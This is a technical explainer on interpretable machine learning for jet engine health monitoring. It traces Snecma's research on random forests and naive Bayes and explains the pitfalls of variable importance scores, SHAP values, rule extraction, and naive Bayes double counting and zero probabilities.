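The group tried more difficult signals only with random forests. In a July 2014 paper that classified signals only as healthy or faulty, Rabenoro and colleagues replaced the bell-curve noise with a lopsided distribution and shortened the signals. They also added a slow wave to 1,200 of the 3,000 healthy signals to imitate a poor correction for flight conditions. The forest's accuracy was 95.7% on the clean data and 80.1% on the difficult data, even though it classified every training signal correctly.

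With only ten selected indicators, the forest scored 94.4% on the clean data and 83.1% on the difficult data, better than with all 810. Selection also chose fewer tests whose assumptions no longer held on the difficult data. Six of the ten indicators selected for the clean data use the F-test, which assumes bell-curve noise, compared with two of the ten for the difficult data.

The signals with extreme outliers, on which the confirmation rules helped, were even harder to classify. Even with 2,565 indicators, including tests for trends, the forest misclassified nearly a quarter of these signals. None of these papers reports how naive Bayes, the readable classifier on which the case for the method depends, performs on difficult data.

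### Better ways to search

Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues returned to indicator selection in *Search Strategies for Binary Feature Selection for a Naive Bayes Classifier* (2015), which compares two approaches. A filter such as mRMR ranks the indicators before anyone builds a classifier. A wrapper adds or removes indicators one at a time and checks how the classifier performs after each change. Wrappers are usually slow, but they are practical with naive Bayes because its score is a sum with one term for each indicator. The program can therefore test a change by adding or subtracting a single term.

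The new simulated data had 814 indicators and gentler trends, which makes the errors hard to compare with the earlier ones.

| Selection method | Indicators kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: relevance only | 422 | 13.9% |
| Filter: mRMR | 19 | 14.4% |
| Wrapper: remove indicators one by one | 27 | 13.1% |
| Wrapper: alternate removing and adding | 122 | 11.7% |

For the last of these searches, the group used the classifier's own estimate of how likely it was to be wrong instead of counting mistakes, because adding one indicator often leaves the count unchanged. The group concluded that developers should avoid filters for naive Bayes, and preferred the search that kept 122 indicators.

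That recommendation is better for accuracy than for operators. A list of 122 indicators is about four times the group's earlier limit of 30, and the same paper warns that operators can examine a decision indicator by indicator only if there are relatively few of them. The best choice within the old limit is the wrapper with 27 indicators. It would avoid about 76 mistakes in 6,000 signals compared with mRMR, but operators would have to read eight more indicators.

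Later research made selection much faster. *Naive Feature Selection* (Askari, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui, 2019) gives an exact way to choose a fixed number of yes-or-no features for naive Bayes by maximising the likelihood of the training data. In tests on text, training took less than 15 seconds on a collection with about 12 million features. The method might do worse on Snecma's indicators because its likelihood assumes that features are independent. There is no obvious reason why maximising that likelihood would exclude near-copies, which spoiled the relevance-only filter.

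### From Snecma to Safran

Rabenoro defended a doctoral thesis on the method in September 2015. Rossi, one of the thesis's two academic supervisors, describes the project in *Health Monitoring* (2015) and calls the naive Bayes classifier a "white box", whereas the group calls it grey in its papers. The thesis also aimed to create a single database of raw readings, processed data and expert analyses, with a labelling tool so that different experts would label the same anomaly in the same way. Such a database would supply the real examples that the experiments lacked. The company was also exploring other methods. *Anomaly Detection Based on Confidence Intervals Using SOM* (2015) used self-organising maps, which place similar engine states close together on a grid that people can look at.

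CFM International, which Safran owns jointly with GE Aerospace, now uses machine learning to monitor the LEAP, the successor to the CFM56 engine. According to *CFM Advances LEAP Engine Health Monitoring* (2024), the system applies probabilistic machine-learning tools to readings from take-off, climb and cruise. CFM credits the system and its support team with 45% more detections and half as many false alerts over the past decade. If the base rate stayed the same, there are now about 2.9 times as many genuine alerts for each false one. CFM gives no starting figures, and it doesn't mention naive Bayes or whether the people who review the alerts can see how the tools produce them.

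Lacaille, who worked on all the 2014 and 2015 papers, has since moved towards neural networks. *Mathematical approaches in artificial intelligence for the digital clone* (Lacaille, 2024) describes a ground system whose first two levels, fixed safety limits and trends for each engine, are still easy to follow. The research built on top of them is much harder to follow. One network estimates how fast turbine blades corrode from the engine's missions, the weather and air pollution. Another generates the readings an engine should produce on a given flight. Lacaille's abstract for a 2026 congress, *From Anomaly Detection to Intelligent Digital Twins*, presents such simulators as the successor to limits and trend statistics.

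Lacaille, in *Compare engines objectively*, writes that there are too few anomalies to learn from directly, so engineers model normal behaviour and look for deviations from it. Unlike the naive Bayes classifier, this approach doesn't require labelled faults.

Using a simulator also changes which part of the system is opaque. In the 2014 method, experts corrected the readings and a readable classifier judged the result. With a simulator, a neural network supplies the expected reading, and the judgement can be a simple comparison. An operator could understand "turbine temperature 15 degrees above the simulation" without being able to trace how the network made its prediction. But if the simulator is wrong about an engine at a hot airport or one that was recently repaired, the operator may have no way to tell.

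The tests do not yet include real faults. In the 2024 talk, Lacaille tested the simulator on faults from what the slides call a "rough dysfunctional simulator" and listed real faults from maintenance shops as the next step.

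## Random forests and variable importance

The random forest was the most accurate classifier in the Snecma group's tests, and the group liked it partly because it can score how much it relies on each indicator. Researchers in many fields use these variable-importance scores, but statisticians have found faults in them for nearly two decades. Some of these faults are worst when a forest has hundreds of near-identical features, as Snecma's did.

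### A single decision tree

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions. The usual way to grow one is CART (classification and regression trees), which starts with all the training cases in one group. It tries every way of splitting the group in two by a single feature and makes the split that leaves the two new groups least mixed in class. Then it does the same to each new group.

CART measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity. If a share p₁ of the group belongs to class 1, a share p₂ to class 2 and so on, then

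G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Gini impurity is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two.

Rabenoro and colleagues report how often each of their 23 selected indicators is positive in each class of set A, the easier of their two simulated data sets, so readers can calculate a split by hand. Half the signals are healthy and a sixth belong to each type of fault, which gives an impurity of 0.667. The table compares two possible first splits.

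| First question | Healthy | Wider scatter | Jump | Trend | Fall in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the U test positive in 2 of 3 consecutive windows? | 1% | 1% | 97% | 94% | 0.226 |
| Is the F-test positive in at least one window? | 2% | 83% | 74% | 78% | 0.202 |

The U test has the highest variable importance. It separates jumps and trends from all other signals. The F-test can then separate signals with wider scatter from healthy ones, and the 23rd indicator can separate trends from jumps.

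Those three questions make a complete tree with four leaves. The printed percentages don't show how the indicators overlap, but whatever the overlap, this tree classifies between 88.4% and 90.2% of the signals in set A correctly. The group's naive Bayes classifier scored 89.1% with all 23 indicators. (The comparison flatters the tree a little, because the percentages include the test signals.)

Without a limit on tree size, CART can keep splitting past four leaves until every leaf contains a single class. By then, the last few splits fit chance patterns in the training data.

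### From one tree to a forest

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, turned this weakness into an advantage by growing many oversized trees, each slightly different, and letting them vote. The recipe is short:

1. From N training cases, draw N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
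2. Grow a tree on the sample. At each split, pick a few features at random and use the best of those. Breiman tried one feature, and also the first whole number below log₂M + 1, where M is the number of features. For Snecma's 810 indicators that would be 10.
3. Let the tree grow to full size.
4. Repeat at least 100 times. To classify a new case, run it through every tree and take the class with the most votes.

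Voting helps only if the trees make different mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and each tree is right 60% of the time. If 101 such trees made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but 101 copies of one tree would still be right only 60% of the time. Real forests fall in between. The random samples and random choice of features are meant to make the trees' mistakes more independent.

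Breiman proved a limit on the error of a forest in these terms. Let s be the forest's strength, which is the average lead, as a share of the votes, of the right class over the most popular wrong one. Let ρ be the average correlation between trees. Then

error ≤ ρ × (1 − s²) / s²

The formula shows what to aim for, but it predicts the actual error poorly. In one of Breiman's experiments, it gives an upper limit of 76% on the error, while the forest's actual error was 2.8%.

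That experiment resembles Snecma's problem. Breiman generated cases from ten classes with 1,000 yes-or-no features, each carrying a little information. When the program considered 25 random features at each split, the average tree was wrong 60% of the time, but the forest was wrong only 2.8% of the time. The lowest error any classifier could achieve was 1.0%. Naive Bayes was wrong 6.2% of the time, even though Breiman had made the features independent, as naive Bayes assumes. Breiman added that dependence between the features would make naive Bayes worse, as happened with Snecma's 810 overlapping indicators.

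### Testing on the cases each tree missed

Each training case has about a 37% chance of being left out of a bootstrap sample. Breiman calls the left-out cases out-of-bag, and they can serve as a test set without setting aside extra data. For each training case, the program counts only the votes of trees trained without it and compares the winning class with the true class. The share of correct predictions is the out-of-bag accuracy.

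The out-of-bag estimate is attractive when labelled faults are scarce, because the developer doesn't have to set any aside for testing. Breiman expected it to be slightly pessimistic, since only about a third of the trees vote on each case. In Snecma's 2015 paper, the out-of-bag accuracy on set A was 92.3%, compared with 93.5% on separate test signals. On the noisier 2014 data, however, Rabenoro and colleagues got a higher accuracy out-of-bag (82.8%) than on the test signals (80.1%).

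With real engines, the out-of-bag estimate could be much too optimistic. If the data include ten records from one failing engine, a tree trained without one of them has probably been trained on several of the others, so the omitted record isn't a new case. The developer would need to leave out all of an engine's records together.

### Two ways to score a feature

The first importance score adds up the falls in impurity. Each time a tree splits on feature j, the program takes the fall in Gini impurity at that split, ΔG, and multiplies it by w, the share of the tree's training cases that reached the split. With T trees,

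impurity importance of j = (1/T) × Σ w × ΔG, summed over every split on j in every tree

This costs almost nothing to compute, because the program has already worked out each ΔG while growing the trees.

The second score measures what happens when a feature becomes useless. The program takes a tree's out-of-bag cases, shuffles the values of feature j among them and runs them through the tree again. Shuffling keeps the same number of "yes" values but gives them to the wrong cases. If a is the tree's accuracy before shuffling and a′ its accuracy afterwards,

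permutation importance of j = (1/T) × Σ (a − a′), summed over all trees

Breiman's paper instead let the whole forest vote on the out-of-bag cases after the shuffle and reported how much the error of that vote rose. The two versions can give completely different results.

In Breiman's data on diabetes, shuffling each variable's values showed that variable 2 was by far the most important, followed by variable 8. A forest with only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, because variable 8 carries much of the same information, but adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. A developer who kept the two top-ranked variables would therefore have had a less accurate forest than one who kept variables 2 and 6.

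### Three identical indicators

An extreme case shows the trouble with shared information most clearly. Suppose half the engines are faulty, and three indicators, A, B and C, are identical and always right. The forest has 99 trees, each with a single split. Because the indicators are equally good, each tree uses one of them at random, so that each indicator appears in, say, 33 trees.

Shuffling A lowers the accuracy of the 33 trees that use it from 100% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The other 66 trees are unaffected, so the average loss per tree is 33/99 × 0.5, or about 0.17. If A had been the only indicator, all 99 trees would have used it and the loss would have been 0.5.

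Measured on the whole forest's vote, shuffling A costs nothing, since the 66 unaffected trees always outvote the other 33.

| Score | Lone indicator | Each of three copies | Three copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Shuffling, averaged tree by tree | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Shuffling, whole forest's vote | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure slightly different things. An engineer who looked only at the middle column and deleted every indicator with a score of 0 would delete all three.

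Snecma's indicators come close to this case. Before removing duplicates, the group had 504 versions of each of its three statistical tests. If 40 versions were interchangeable, each would score 0.0125, while a single version without copies would score 0.5. A much weaker indicator with no copies could easily rank above all 40. Random feature selection spreads the importance further, because the best version is usually not among the ten features drawn for a split and the tree uses a near-copy instead.

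The Snecma papers report no variable importance values. The group ranked its indicators with mRMR instead, which was probably the better choice because mRMR penalises indicators that nearly duplicate others. But this leaves the forest without importance values, the one thing that was supposed to make it readable.

The scores also depend on how common faults are in the data. If a classifier relies on a single indicator that is positive for 90% of faulty engines and 0.1% of healthy ones, shuffling that indicator lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points when half the engines are faulty. When one engine in 1,000 is faulty, shuffling lowers accuracy by only 0.18 points, because almost every engine is healthy. So an importance score from a balanced simulation can't be compared with one from a real fleet.

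### Features with many possible values

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested importance scores on features with different numbers of possible values. Each simulated dataset had 120 cases, one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories.

In the first setup, none of the five features was related to the class, so all should have scored the same. Over 1,000 simulations, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Permutation importance correctly averaged about zero for every feature, but it varied much more from run to run for the feature with 20 categories, so that feature could look important by chance in any single run.

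The researchers then made the two-category feature informative and counted how often it got the highest permutation score in the standard forest and in a repaired version. The table's first column gives the chance of a "yes" label in each category.

| Chance of "yes" | Standard forest | Repaired forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
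| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

At the weakest signal, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random, which would succeed 20% of the time.

Random forest importance scores can favor features with many categories for two reasons. A feature with two categories can split the cases in only one way, but a feature with four can split them in seven ways and a feature with 20 in 524,287. With that many possible splits, one is likely to look good by chance. Bootstrap sampling adds to the bias because it repeats some cases, which exaggerates accidental patterns. A corrected forest chooses features with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, and draws its samples without replacement.

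Snecma's indicators all have two values, so impurity importance's bias towards variables with many values can't favour one over another. That bias would return if somebody mixed them with raw temperatures. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) report in *The revival of the Gini importance?* that impurity importance also favours genetic markers whose rarer variant is fairly common. The same presumably holds for indicators, so the score would undervalue those that are rarely positive. Operators need these most because they seldom raise false alarms. Nembrini and colleagues offer a corrected score that is almost as fast to compute.

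Strobl and colleagues recommend repeating the whole importance calculation with different random seeds before interpreting any ranking, since the scores change from one shuffle to the next. They advise against interpreting the size of the scaled scores that R's *randomForest* package produces by default, because those depend on the number of trees.

### Shuffling creates impossible cases

Shuffling one feature while leaving the others unchanged can produce impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on what the model predicts for them.

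Many of Snecma's indicators are logically dependent in this way. One indicator is positive if a U test detects a change in at least one window, and another is positive if the same test detects a change in two of three consecutive windows. The second can't be positive unless the first is. Shuffling the values of either indicator creates signals in which the second is positive and the first is not, a combination that never occurs in the trees' training data.

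Hooker and Mentch showed the effect in a simulation where they knew the correct ranking. The output was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. Features 1 and 2 were strongly correlated (a coefficient of 0.9), and the rest were independent. With 2,000 cases per run, shuffling ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, for both random forests and small neural networks. It often ranked them above feature 9 too, which had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct. Linear regression ranked them correctly either way, because a weighted sum behaves the same way outside the data as inside.

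In a second experiment, only the first of two correlated features affected the output. In the training data, the two were almost always both high or both low, but shuffling creates many cases with one high and the other low. A tree puts each of these cases in a leaf with training cases from either the high end or the low end, depending on which feature it happened to split on there. Changing the irrelevant feature therefore changes the prediction, which makes that feature look important.

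The effect also appears in real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values without retraining the forest, but near the bottom when they retrained after shuffling. Somebody choosing features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which seems to matter more.

Correlation can make a feature's importance score too high or too low. Exact copies of a feature split the credit, which lowers each one's score, while correlated features can get too much credit because their scores are based partly on impossible cases. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of donor organs, also warns of both errors. Readers can't tell from a single score which error has occurred.

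Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, argue that whether high importance scores for correlated predictors count as bias depends on the purpose of the analysis. An engineer looking for every sensor that reacts to a worn bearing may want all the correlated ones ranked near the top, but the same ranking could mislead one trying to find the cause of the wear.

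### Conditional and grouped importance

Most of the proposed fixes avoid creating impossible cases. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposes shuffling a feature only among cases that are similar in the features correlated with it. In the pregnancy example, that means shuffling among women only. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) improves the method and adds a threshold that lets users control how strictly it adjusts for the other features.

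Hooker and Mentch prefer retraining. This means dropping a feature or shuffling its values, training a new model on the changed data, and measuring how much accuracy falls. In their simulations, both versions of retraining and conditional shuffling all ranked the features in the same order. But retraining once per indicator would mean training 810 more forests for Snecma, and conditional shuffling requires a model of how each feature depends on the others.

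Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, including Rudin, in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), trace the errors to extrapolation and propose three alternatives. One uses knockoffs, which are artificial stand-ins for a feature that have the same relationship to the other features as the original but carry no extra information about the class.

None of these fixes helps with exact copies. If A, B and C are identical, shuffling A among cases that agree on B and C changes nothing, and a forest retrained without A is just as accurate, so all three indicators get a conditional importance of zero. Zero is the correct measure of what A adds to the others, but with hundreds of near-copies, nearly every indicator would score close to zero and the ranking would mostly be noise.

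Grouped importance is more useful here. The program shuffles or removes all related features at once, so the three copies together get the correct total of 0.5. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain. Snecma's indicators already fall into groups by test, and with several readings per engine they could also be grouped by sensor or subsystem. "Jump tests on turbine temperature" is also a far more meaningful entry in a ranking than "U test, window 50, level 0.005, spacing 5".

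### Explaining a single alert

Even a perfect importance ranking is the same for every engine, so an operator who wants to know why the forest flagged a particular engine needs an explanation of that case. Several methods can produce one.

*Random Forests for Regression and Classification*, a set of lecture slides, describes a per-case version of permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature raises the out-of-bag error for one case. Operators can't compute this for a new alert because it requires the true class, which they are still trying to determine.

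Other methods don't need the correct label in advance. Haddouchi and Berrado describe one that counts how often each feature appears on the paths a case takes through the trees. Another records how often two cases end in the same leaf. An operator could use it to find the past engines most similar to the one that triggered the alert and see what was wrong with them.

The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the forest's output for this engine and its average output. The output could be the share of trees that vote "fault".

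Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. If M is the number of features, the SHAP value of feature j is

SHAP(j) = Σ w(S) × [v(S with j) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain j, and the weights add up to 1. It equals the average change in the output from learning feature j, across all possible orders of learning the features.

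In the forest with three identical indicators, the expected share of votes for a fault is 0.5 before any indicator is known. For an engine with all three positive, learning A determines the votes of 33 of the 99 trees and raises the share to 0.67. Learning B raises it to 0.83, and learning C raises it to 1. Each indicator gets a SHAP value of 0.17, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 1.

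Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020) point out in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* how quickly the work of calculating Shapley values grows with the number of features. The direct calculation needs one model for every combination of features, so three features need eight models. For 23 indicators that would be 8.4 million models, and for 810 the number has 244 digits. Approximations and sampling reduce the work. For forests, TreeExplainer works along the branches of each tree instead of going through every combination.

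SHAP values can be added together, which is convenient for data like Snecma's. If 40 near-identical jump tests contribute 0.0125 each, the program can show the operator one line, "jump tests: 0.5", instead of 40 separate lines with tiny values.

Shapley values also have limits that matter to an operator. One arises because the program must fill in values for the features that v(S) treats as unknown. If it draws them at random regardless of the known features, it can again produce impossible cases such as pregnant men. If it draws only values that fit the known features, it can give credit to an indicator that the forest never uses. Suppose a forest uses only indicator A, and indicator B is an exact copy of A. Under the second method, knowing B is as good as knowing A, so each gets 0.25. The operator would see half the alert attributed to B, which the forest ignores.

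SHAP values also don't show how the reasons combine. Two classifiers might use the same two indicators, a jump in turbine temperature and a rise in vibration, each positive half the time and independent of the other. The first raises an alert only if both are positive, and the second if either one is. For an engine with both positive, each classifier's SHAP values divide the credit equally, at 0.375 each in the first and 0.125 each in the second, so a chart showing each indicator's percentage of the credit would look the same for both. If the operator then learns that the temperature sensor was faulty, the alert should be dropped under the first classifier but stands under the second, which a person could tell at once from the two rules.

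SHAP is one of several importance methods, and they give different results, which Rengasamy and colleagues see as a problem for safety-critical work. They combined the results of several importance methods and several models, and their combined method had 15% less error than existing methods on artificial data with known answers. They also recommend removing correlated features first, since the scores may otherwise be more or less random. For Snecma's indicators, that would mean doing most of the selection before computing any explanations.

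### Turning a forest into a list of rules

Haddouchi and Berrado classified 57 of the 59 papers in their survey as post hoc. They count variable importance among the exceptions because it comes from the forest's own processing. That classification is lenient, since permutation scores also require extra runs after training. About 40% of the methods extract rules from the forest, which Haddouchi and Berrado consider probably the easiest kind of explanation for people to follow, as long as the rules are short and few.

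SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set) is one of these methods, and two of its four researchers, including lead author Bénard, worked at Safran Tech, the research centre of Snecma's parent group. Every node in every tree defines a rule, such as "temperature of at least 65°F and visibility under 150 miles", and a forest yields around 10,000 of them. SIRUS counts how often each rule appears and keeps the most frequent, on the theory that a pattern found by many trees is probably real. It then removes rules that follow from others and gives each remaining rule a weight. To make trees agree more often, it lets them split each feature at only about ten places.

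The version of SIRUS published in 2020 predicts numbers instead of classes. It grew about 9,000 trees on records of ozone levels in Los Angeles and reduced them to 11 rules. The top rule, which appeared in 29% of the trees, predicts an ozone level of 7 when the temperature is below 65°F and 19 otherwise. The researchers compared SIRUS with full forests and single trees on eight public data sets, four of which are shown in the table. The last three columns give the share of the variation that each method failed to explain, so lower is better. Stability is the share of rules that two lists have in common when SIRUS trains on different parts of the data.

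| Data set | Rules | Stability | Forest | SIRUS | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 12 | 69% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Ozone | 11 | 62% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Computer performance | 9 | 86% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Abalone | 8 | 75% | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

On the diabetes data set, SIRUS's 12 rules predicted practically as well as a random forest that performs about 10,000 operations. On the computer performance data set, its rules left more than twice as much variance unexplained as the forest did. Across all eight data sets, SIRUS beat a single tree on four, tied on one and lost on three. Its clearest advantage is stability, which ranged from 58% to 96%, compared with 18% to 59% for the two competing rule methods.

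SIRUS is a post hoc explanation if the forest raises the alerts and the rules only describe the forest, in which case the rules can be wrong about a particular alert. If a company instead uses the forest only to find the rules and makes its predictions with them, the rules are an interpretable model.

SIRUS might struggle with Snecma's 810 indicators for the same reason that importance scores do. It selects rules by how often they appear, so 40 interchangeable indicators would divide one strong pattern into 40 rules, each appearing in a fortieth as many trees, and all 40 could fall below the cut-off. SIRUS performed almost as well when the researchers added extra features, but those features were shuffled copies that carried no information. The researchers noticed a mild form of the problem in the ozone rules, where two nearly identical rules about the same measurement shared their weight.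 Developers would probably have to merge or remove near-duplicate indicators before growing the forest.

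## Naive Bayes and its conditional probabilities

Near-duplicate indicators harm naive Bayes far more than they harm a random forest, but an operator can trace a naive Bayes classification by hand. For each class, the classifier stores a prior probability (how common the class is) and a list of conditional probabilities (the chance that each indicator is positive when the signal belongs to that class). The Snecma group's table, used in the last section's decision-tree example, lists these conditional probabilities for the group's 23 selected indicators.

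### From Bayes' rule to naive Bayes

Write c for a class and x₁ to x_k for the answers of the k indicators. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class once the answers are known:

p(c | x₁, …, x_k) = p(c) × p(x₁, …, x_k | c) / p(x₁, …, x_k)

The first factor is the prior, and the second is the likelihood, which is how often signals of class c produce exactly this combination of answers. The denominator is the same for every class, so the program can ignore it, multiply the prior by the likelihood for each class, and scale the results to add up to 1.

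The likelihood is the hard part. With 23 yes-or-no indicators there are 8.4 million combinations of answers, and the group had only 1,000 signals of each fault to count from. Naive Bayes gets around this by assuming that the indicators are independent within each class, so that their probabilities simply multiply:

p(x₁, …, x_k | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c) × … × p(x_k | c)

Now the program needs only 23 probabilities per class, or 92 for four classes, and can estimate each one by counting. According to the tutorial *Bayes and Naive Bayes Classifier* (2014), this is why the method doesn't need a data set that grows exponentially with the number of features.

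The assumption that features are independent given the class is nearly always false, which is why the method is called naive. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher estimated disease probabilities without this assumption, using the records of patients with acute abdominal pain. Bayesian networks, which the next section covers, assume independence between some features but not others.

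### One signal, worked by hand

In this example, three indicators from the list by Rabenoro and colleagues are positive for a signal from set A. Confu(2,3) is positive because a U test found a change in the average in 2 of 3 consecutive windows. F test is positive because an F test found a change in scatter in at least one window, and ratef(0.1) because an F test found such a change in at least 10% of all windows. These are the first, second and fourth indicators on the list, and the table shows how often each one is positive in each class.

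| Indicator | Healthy | Wider scatter | Jump | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confu(2,3) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 97.1% | 93.9% |
| F test | 2.1% | 83.0% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| ratef(0.1) | 0.17% | 69.0% | 51.8% | 22.1% |

With priors of 1/2 for a healthy signal and 1/6 for each type of fault, the product for a jump is 1/6 × 0.971 × 0.742 × 0.518, or 0.0622. The same calculation gives 0.0269 for a trend, 0.0010 for wider scatter and 0.0000002 for a healthy signal. Dividing each product by the sum of all four gives the final probabilities, in the last row below. The rows above it show how the probabilities change with each answer.

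| Answers so far | Healthy | Wider scatter | Jump | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| confu(2,3) positive | 1.6% | 0.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |
| F test also positive | 0.04% | 0.6% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| ratef(0.1) also positive | 0.0002% | 1.2% | 69% | 30% |

The U test almost rules out a healthy engine and wider scatter, but leaves a jump and a trend about equally likely. The F test hardly helps to choose between them. It reacts to a jump as well as to wider scatter, because a half-window that contains the jump holds both low and high readings. The stricter F-test indicator, however, is positive for about half the jumps and less than a quarter of the trends, so a positive result makes a jump more likely.

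An operator can see from this table that the alert is well supported, but that "jump" has a probability of only 69%. The remaining indicators can reduce this uncertainty. The 23rd indicator is positive for 67.3% of trends and 0.3% of jumps. If it is also positive here, the probability of a trend rises to 99%. If it is negative, the probability of a jump rises to 86%.

### Adding up points

Multiplying small probabilities is awkward, so people who want to read a naive Bayes classifier usually compare two classes at a time and take logarithms. The odds of a jump against a healthy engine are the prior odds multiplied by one ratio per indicator. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

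log₂(odds) = log₂(prior odds) + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k

where w_j = log₂ [ p(x_j | jump) / p(x_j | healthy) ]

Each w is called a weight of evidence. With base-2 logarithms, a weight of 1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them. The table breaks down the classification of the signal above, and each column compares the jump class with one of the other classes.

| Contribution | Jump against healthy | Jump against trend | Jump against wider scatter |
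|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| confu(2,3) positive | +6.55 | +0.05 | +6.46 |
| F test positive | +5.17 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| ratef(0.1) positive | +8.28 | +1.23 | −0.41 |
| Total | +18.42 | +1.21 | +5.89 |
| Odds | 350,000 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 59 to 1 |

The first column of points shows why the classifier raised an alert, and the second shows why it diagnosed a jump rather than a trend. The two decisions depend on different indicators. For example, the U test adds 6.55 points towards an alert but practically none towards the diagnosis.

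Negative results also have weights. A positive result from the F-test indicator, ratef(0.1), adds 8.28 points to the evidence for a jump rather than a healthy engine, but a negative result subtracts only 1.05, because nearly half of all jumps fail to trigger the indicator. The U-test indicator, confu(2,3), adds 6.55 points when positive and subtracts 5.09 when negative, so it provides strong evidence either way.

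An operator who distrusts an indicator can also strike out its points and add up the rest. Without ratef(0.1), the signal above is still almost certainly faulty, but a jump and a trend are equally likely again. Striking out one feature of a random forest means running the forest again, and there is no standard way to choose a replacement value.

### Nomograms and what the operator sees

A nomogram is a chart that lets an operator do this addition with a ruler. Each indicator has a horizontal line with a mark for "yes" and a mark for "no", placed according to their points. The line for ratef(0.1), for example, would run from −1.05 to +8.28. The operator adds up the points for each answer, finds the total on a scale at the bottom and reads the probability printed beside it. A long line means the indicator can change the total a lot, so the same chart shows both how the whole model works and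 why it reached a particular verdict. On a screen, a program can draw the points as bars to the left and right of zero and sort them by length.

A nomogram compares only two classes. For the Snecma classifier, a designer would need one chart to distinguish faulty from healthy and others to distinguish the types of fault, or would have to show the points for the two highest-scoring classes.

Rabenoro and colleagues proposed a plainer display for the operator, a table of the selected indicators with their conditional probabilities. In the same paper, they call naive Bayes decisions "very easy to understand" because of these probabilities, but concede that the table "does not 'explain' the decisions made by the Naive Bayes classifier".

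The concession seems right for the table as printed. The table contains neither the priors nor the weights, and few people can multiply 23 percentages in their heads. It also omits the indicators' settings to save space, so four rows are labelled "U test" and another four "confu(3,5)". With the priors, the points and proper labels added, the display would show every step of the calculation. Even then, the calculation might not deserve trust, because the same table shows three ways it can go badly wrong.

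### Counting the same evidence again

If confu(2,3) is positive, the odds of a jump against a healthy engine, leaving the priors aside, are 0.971/0.0103, or about 94 to 1. If two of the plain U-test indicators, the third and seventh on the list, are also positive, naive Bayes multiplies these odds by 36 and by 48, giving about 160,000 to 1.

All three indicators run the same test on the same readings with slightly different settings. If every healthy signal that wrongly triggers the first indicator also triggers the other two, their answers add no information, and the odds are still about 90 to 1. The published figures aren't enough to work out where the true odds lie between these values, because they don't show how often the indicators are positive together.

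The first 13 of the 14 U-test indicators on the list are all positive for about 90% or more of jumps. When all 13 are positive, naive Bayes gives odds of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1. The group had only 3,000 healthy signals, and one of them triggered even the strictest of these indicators, so the data can't support odds above a few thousand to one.

The worked example has a mild case of the same problem. If the two F-test indicators use the same window length and significance level, ratef(0.1) can be positive only when the F test is, so the F test's 5.17 points count the same evidence twice. Leaving them out raises the probability of a jump only from 69% to 70%, but it makes the probability that the engine is healthy 36 times as high, at 0.007%.

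### One zero can outvote everything else

The 23rd indicator was positive for none of the 3,000 healthy signals and none of the 1,000 with wider scatter, so the group reported both probabilities as 0. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities for all the indicators, so a positive result on this one rules out both classes whatever the other 22 show.

Suppose a software error turns the 23rd indicator positive on a healthy engine while the other 22 are correctly negative. A trend would almost never leave all 22 negative, so the product for a trend is only about 7 × 10⁻²³. But the product for a healthy engine is exactly zero, so the classifier reports a trend with a probability of practically 100%.

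The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small imaginary count before dividing. In the simplest version, the developer adds one imaginary positive signal and one imaginary negative signal to each class:

smoothed probability = (positive signals + 1) / (all signals + 2)

Zero out of 3,000 becomes 1/3,002, or 0.03%. With that small change, the engine in the example has a 99.998% probability of being healthy.

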